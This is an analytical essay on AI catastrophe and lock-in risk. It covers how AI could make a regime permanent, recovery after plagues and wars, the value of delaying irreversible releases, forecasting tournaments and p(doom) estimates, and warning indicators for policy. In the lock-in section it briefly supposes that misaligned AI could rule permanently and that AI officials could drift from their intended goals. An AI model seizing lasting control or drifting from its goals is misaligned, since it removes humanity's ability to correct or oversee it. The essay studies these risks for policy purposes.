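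Regimes have mostly fallen to foreign invasion, the death of a leader, changes in technology and values, or rebellion. Removing only some of these threats would prolong a regime without making it permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance each year of falling to a coup or revolt, 1% of losing a war and 1% of breaking up over who succeeds the leader. It will last about 25 years on average. If loyal robots make coups and revolts impossible, the average rises to 50 years. If AI systems that never die also run the government, it rises to 100. The regime becomes permanent only if no foreign enemy could defeat it.

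Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that already has uncontested economic and military power worldwide. Its AI systems could watch for anyone building a rival force. They could also store the institution's goals as data in many places and correct errors by comparing copies. If each of five copies independently had a 1% chance of damage in a given year, the chance that most of them were damaged that year would be about 0.001%. As long as most copies were intact, the system could use them to repair the rest. To stop AI officials from slowly changing their goals, the institution could reset them to an earlier state or have many versions vote on difficult decisions.

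They are especially confident that a regime could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could halt economic growth and new ideas. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the intended goals, which depends on solving the alignment problem. If nobody solves it, they think misaligned AI could rule permanently instead. They stress that they are describing what would be feasible, not what is likely.

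Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once people had made all the major ones. If defense then had a lasting advantage, for example because star systems were easy to defend, those in power could keep it indefinitely. This scenario is much more speculative than one involving automated police on Earth, and a regime could outlast everyone now alive without expanding into space.

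The argument gives a good explanation of why the usual causes of a regime's fall might disappear. It contains less on whether anyone would gain worldwide dominance in the first place, and prevention would have to happen before then. Some lock-in could also be desirable. A society might want to make basic rights or a ban on the worst weapons permanent, while leaving everything else open to a vote.

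### Recovery after plague, war and collapse

People have rebuilt after enormous losses. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. England's population didn't return to its earlier level until the seventeenth century, but its courts and towns kept working. Surviving laborers eventually earned more because there were fewer of them, though Parliament tried to cap wages in 1351, with little lasting success.

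Recovery from war has often been faster. By the late 1950s, Hiroshima had about as many people as before the atomic bomb. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) studied the bombing of Japan and found that most cities regained their relative size within about 15 years.

The record after states collapse is more mixed. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, and the country had no permanent replacement until 2012. After Roman rule ended in Britain in the early fifth century, people there stopped minting coins and making pottery on a wheel, and didn't start again for roughly two centuries or longer.

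These cases make it less likely that a disaster short of extinction would end civilization. Survivors would be spread over many places with different conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki rightly say that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of the survivors could adapt. AI might even help, since survivors with a working computer could use a model to get advice on farming or medicine.

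But these cases offer only limited reassurance about AI. English laborers gained after the plague because landowners needed them. If AI did the work, owners could rebuild without giving survivors better terms. Germany and Japan changed their governments after 1945 because foreign armies had defeated them, but a worldwide regime would face no foreign army. Disempowerment might also happen without a collapse, which would leave nothing to rebuild and no obvious moment to begin recovering.

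Several disasters could also happen at once. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers a future in which cyberattacks, disinformation, job losses and other harms interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. Bales calls this plausible enough to investigate, though not inevitable. As with Bostrom's black balls, the historical record can't include a disaster that left nobody to study it.

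### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a natural area that it could never restore. They showed that if waiting will bring useful information, an irreversible step should meet a higher standard than a reversible one, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. This is because developing the land now means giving up the chance to act on what people learn later.

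Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company publish a model's weights. Publication is equally likely to bring $100 billion in benefits or do $60 billion in damage, so publishing now is worth $20 billion on average. Suppose also that a year of testing would show whether the model is safe, and that the delay would cost $10 billion if it is. Waiting is then worth $45 billion on average, because the government can stop the release if the model is dangerous.

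With a perfect test, publishing now is better only if:

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the model is safe, *d* is the cost of delaying a safe model, and *L* is the damage from a dangerous one. In the example, a delay would be too expensive only if it cost more than $60 billion. If the government could undo a bad release after only $5 billion of damage, that threshold would fall to $5 billion.

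Waiting is better than publishing now only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If the test is right 80% of the time, waiting is still worth $30 billion. If the test reveals nothing and the company publishes anyway a year later, waiting is worth only $15 billion, which is less than publishing now.

The best reply to Arrow and Fisher's argument, as applied to AI, is that delay also does irreversible harm. About 60 million people die each year. If wide access to very powerful AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. A rival might also use the delay to gain a permanent lead. These harms belong in *d*, and if they are large enough, going ahead is the better choice under the same formula. But society can usually choose again after a year's delay and cannot after an existential catastrophe, so the size of *L* matters a great deal.

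Some things about a model can be learned only by letting people use it. Renting out a model before publishing its weights is a sensible compromise, because the company can learn from real customers and still withdraw access, which it can't do once the weights are public. A temporary restriction can also become hard to lift if the companies it protects from competition lobby to keep it.

Gradual changes are harder to handle this way, because there is no single decision to postpone. A firm that stops training beginners can resume next year, and it has no reason to count what society loses if every firm does the same. A government could require or pay employers to keep training some beginners. In the profession of 40,000, training 250 beginners a year instead of 1,000 would eventually leave a stable workforce of 10,000, including people able to teach. At $60,000 per beginner, that would cost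 $15 million a year.

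## How much of this can anyone predict?

Delaying an irreversible step helps only if people learn something in the meantime, so it matters how much anyone can know in advance about the effects of very powerful AI. Some well-known arguments that people can know almost nothing are right about details and distant outcomes, but they don't rule out more modest forecasts.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

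The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future discoveries, and knowing a discovery in advance would mean it had already been made.

The atomic bomb shows how badly even experts can misjudge a new technology. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the US armed forces, said the bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but without recent nuclear physics, nobody would have had reason to think that two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city. If AI leads to a comparable discovery, today's experts could be just as wrong about what a small group can do.

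Popper accepted, though, that people can predict what will happen under given conditions. An economist can say that a shortage of chips will raise their price without knowing what anyone will invent next year. Some trends also continue through inventions that nobody foresaw. Nobody in the 1960s could have described a modern chip, yet the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026).

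Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1993 that human models of the future stop working once minds greater than ours drive events. To predict exactly what such a mind would do, a person would have to be as intelligent as it is. However, a beginner at chess who can't predict a strong program's moves can still predict that it will win. The beginner can do this because he knows the program's goal, but people might not know an AI system's goals. Vinge's argument therefore applies best to AI that is far beyond human ability and acts for itself, and much less to what criminals, hospitals and legislatures would do if expert-level AI were cheap.

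In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that nobody had predicted the final effects of printing or fire. He thought society should go ahead with AI despite the warnings of extinction, because any particular story about the distant future is unlikely to come true. But some people did foresee the direction of the change printing would bring. In 1515, two years before Luther's protest, Pope Leo X banned printing without the Church's approval because he thought printers were spreading religious errors. He didn't foresee Protestantism, but he was right that the press threatened the Church's control of doctrine. The blogger Scott Alexander also objected that if the outcome is unpredictable, we can't assume it will be fine.

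### How well forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran a tournament to forecast existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of such exercises, consider it the best attempt up to that time. The 169 participants made forecasts and spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Some were experts on AI, pandemics or other threats. The rest were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on questions such as elections and wars. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

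By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of those results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

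The results don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no detectable relationship with views on long-term risk. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that current trends would continue.

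The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. Late that year, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three, which makes the jump less impressive, but it still happened years ahead of the forecast.

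In another example, from spring 2026, the panel estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began. Less than three weeks later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

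These errors are a reason to expect high test scores earlier than the median expert does. They are weaker evidence about AI's effects on society, because AI has so far done worse at real work than on tests, and most organisations have adopted it slowly. The experts are also very unsure. The spring survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Even for 2030, the *International AI Safety Report* treats anything from a slowdown to a dramatic acceleration as plausible.

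Averages also hide how much experts differ. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

### What the surveys say about catastrophe

In late spring 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to kill at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the median estimates.

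| Chance of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Both groups roughly doubled their estimates when asked to assume rapid progress, and optimists and pessimists agreed that slower progress would make the risk much lower. Conditional forecasts like these are compatible with Popper's argument.

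But the superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. In the 2022 tournament, they put the chance of a similar catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). AI then advanced much faster than they had expected, and they say faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, yet the 2026 figure is hardly higher. The two surveys had different participants, so perhaps no one failed to update. Still, the small change suggests that the figures depend more on people's general outlook than on the evidence of the past four years.

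*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, and its numbers look far more alarming. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated how much harm each of 24 risks from AI might do in the next five years. If governments and companies took no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and unemployment and inequality.

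The estimates differ mainly because they define catastrophe differently. The Delphi study counted anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilization. Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage in 2005, would meet the financial threshold. The institute's question required about 800 million deaths, so someone could accept both sets of numbers.

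Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures describe what experts believe, not how often such events happen, and that small changes to the rating scale could move a risk above or below 10%. Some experts may have focused on financial losses because they are easier to count. The risks also overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some disasters twice. When experts were asked for their top three concerns, their answers varied widely, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The study is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating how large any of them is.

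### Are probabilities of doom worth anything?

Many people in AI give a p(doom), their personal estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone or cause a comparable disaster. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates as high as 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates 10% to 20% but says that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

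*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, AI as Normal Technology, 2024) makes a detailed case against using these numbers in policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. No such class exists for extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, though nobody has ever seen one, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to frequency. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on inventions and governments.

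That leaves the forecaster's track record, which can't settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.01%. A year without a catastrophe is only about 1% more likely under the second forecast than under the first. If both forecasters seemed equally credible at first, it would take about 70 such years for the second to seem twice as credible. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which could push experts' estimates up.

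*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology's 2026 reissue of the essay, doesn't object to forecasting in general. It says Narayanan advises the institute's panel and finds it extremely valuable. A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal makes a related criticism, arguing that the focus on extinction distracts from catastrophes that wouldn't kill everyone. It argues that people should examine how each disaster could happen instead of trading precise-looking numbers.

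The usual reply is that nobody can avoid estimating probabilities, because every decision contains an implicit forecast, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues. A government that does nothing about a danger is acting as if the danger were too unlikely to justify acting. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restricting AI, it is also too uncertain for them to claim confidently that restrictions would make things worse.

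Both sides have a point, and how much the forecasts matter depends on how much a proposed measure costs. Suppose a measure would cut by a tenth the chance that AI kills 800 million people by 2030, and a government will pay up to $10 million to save a life. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worth taking as long as the chance of catastrophe is above one in 800,000, which is far below both of the panel's medians. If it costs $1 trillion, the chance has to be above 0.125%, so the measure is worth taking on the experts' median of 0.3% but not on the superforecasters' 0.1%.

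So a government can take cheap measures without deciding whose estimate is right, but the most expensive ones require an estimate that nobody can justify well. The example also assumes that the measure works and does no harm, which may be just as hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

### Which links have a trend to follow

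The five links of the claim differ a great deal in how predictable they are.

| Link | What people can measure | What they mostly have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability becomes cheap | The falling cost of a fixed capability | Which dangerous capability appears next |
| It spreads before society adapts | How far open-weight models lag, and how fast organisations install patches | Whether developers keep publishing weights |
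| Defenses and institutions fail | Results of laboratory trials and staged cyberattacks | How many people will attack, and how governments will respond |
| The damage is very large | Losses from past attacks and epidemics | The size of an attack unlike any before |
| Recovery is impossible | Recovery from past wars, plagues and collapses | Whether anybody could remove a regime that AI kept in power |

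Even for the first link, the direction of change is easier to predict than the date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of doing the same AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. The same fall would take 16 years at a twofold rate and about five at a tenfold rate. A small group could eventually afford the job at any of these rates, but a government that planned to be ready in eight years would be too late if the rate were tenfold. It is harder to predict what AI will be able to do with more computing power than how much computing power there will be.

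Attackers are much harder to count than chips. The earlier calculation about a billion users had three unknown inputs that together could change the answer a thousandfold. Some features of an attack may still be predictable. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) interviews Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a study of how a major AI-assisted terrorist attack might happen. He expects the attackers to use an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one, and says the main concerns are biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Defenders can use this to decide where to look, but not to predict when an attack will happen.

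Public and political reactions can be sudden. In early January 2020, hardly anyone expected that within three months governments would be asking or ordering about half of humanity to stay at home. A government might respond just as strongly to the first serious AI attack, or it might do very little. Forecasts can change the response too. Nielsen points out that a convincing argument that disaster is coming will probably lead people to prevent it, which would make the forecast wrong.

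### Agreeing on a response in advance

An accurate forecast can still miss what matters. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider that customers might get it from laptops and game consoles. Even if they had predicted demand perfectly, the company would have made the wrong machines.

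One way to avoid this is to imagine several futures and look for decisions that work in most of them. A hospital with tested backups is better off whether AI progress slows or speeds up, and whether or not attackers use AI. For costlier measures, a government can name an indicator, the level that would cause concern, and what it will do if that level is reached. The examples below are only illustrations.

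| Indicator | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' success in a laboratory trial with current models | AI doubles it | Mandatory screening of all DNA orders |
| Time for open-weight models to match a restricted model at hacking | Under two months | Emergency money and staff to patch hospitals and water systems |
| Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI | 30% behind other occupations | Payments to employers who train beginners |

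Agreeing on indicators early makes it harder for people to explain away bad news. It also gives people who disagree a question they can settle. In a small survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would predict if certain test results came in. A result that both sceptics and pessimists say would change their minds is a good candidate for an indicator. AI may make such surveys cheaper, since AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But they did significantly worse when the institute tested them on conditional questions about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

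The 2025 laboratory trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably, so a repeat of the same size would probably fail to detect the first row's warning level.

The level also has to be low enough to leave time for the response. If an ability grows exponentially:

level for action = dangerous level × 2^(−response time / doubling time)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can finish tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, and a government needs a year to respond. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the government has to start when AI can do 100-hour tasks. If the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, it has to start at about 10 hours, when the danger still looks remote. Starting that early means more false alarms, so the first responses should be easy to reverse.

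The lack of disasters so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, though many people would prefer to wait for clear evidence of harm. If the chance of a major AI attack were 10% a year, there would still be about a 66% chance of four years passing without one. Nielsen worries that it may take an actual catastrophe to settle the argument. He notes that if people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, and that those who know of a plausible route have good reason not to publish it.

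Small disasters could provide a warning before a large one. In a project that Harford describes, AI systems forecast losses from AI that start at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, partly because people can observe events of that size and learn from them. Learning from smaller events should work for cyberattacks, because many small incidents will probably come before a very large one. The first outbreak of an engineered virus could be the worst, so the warning has to come from a laboratory test, and the government has to be willing to act on it before anyone has died.
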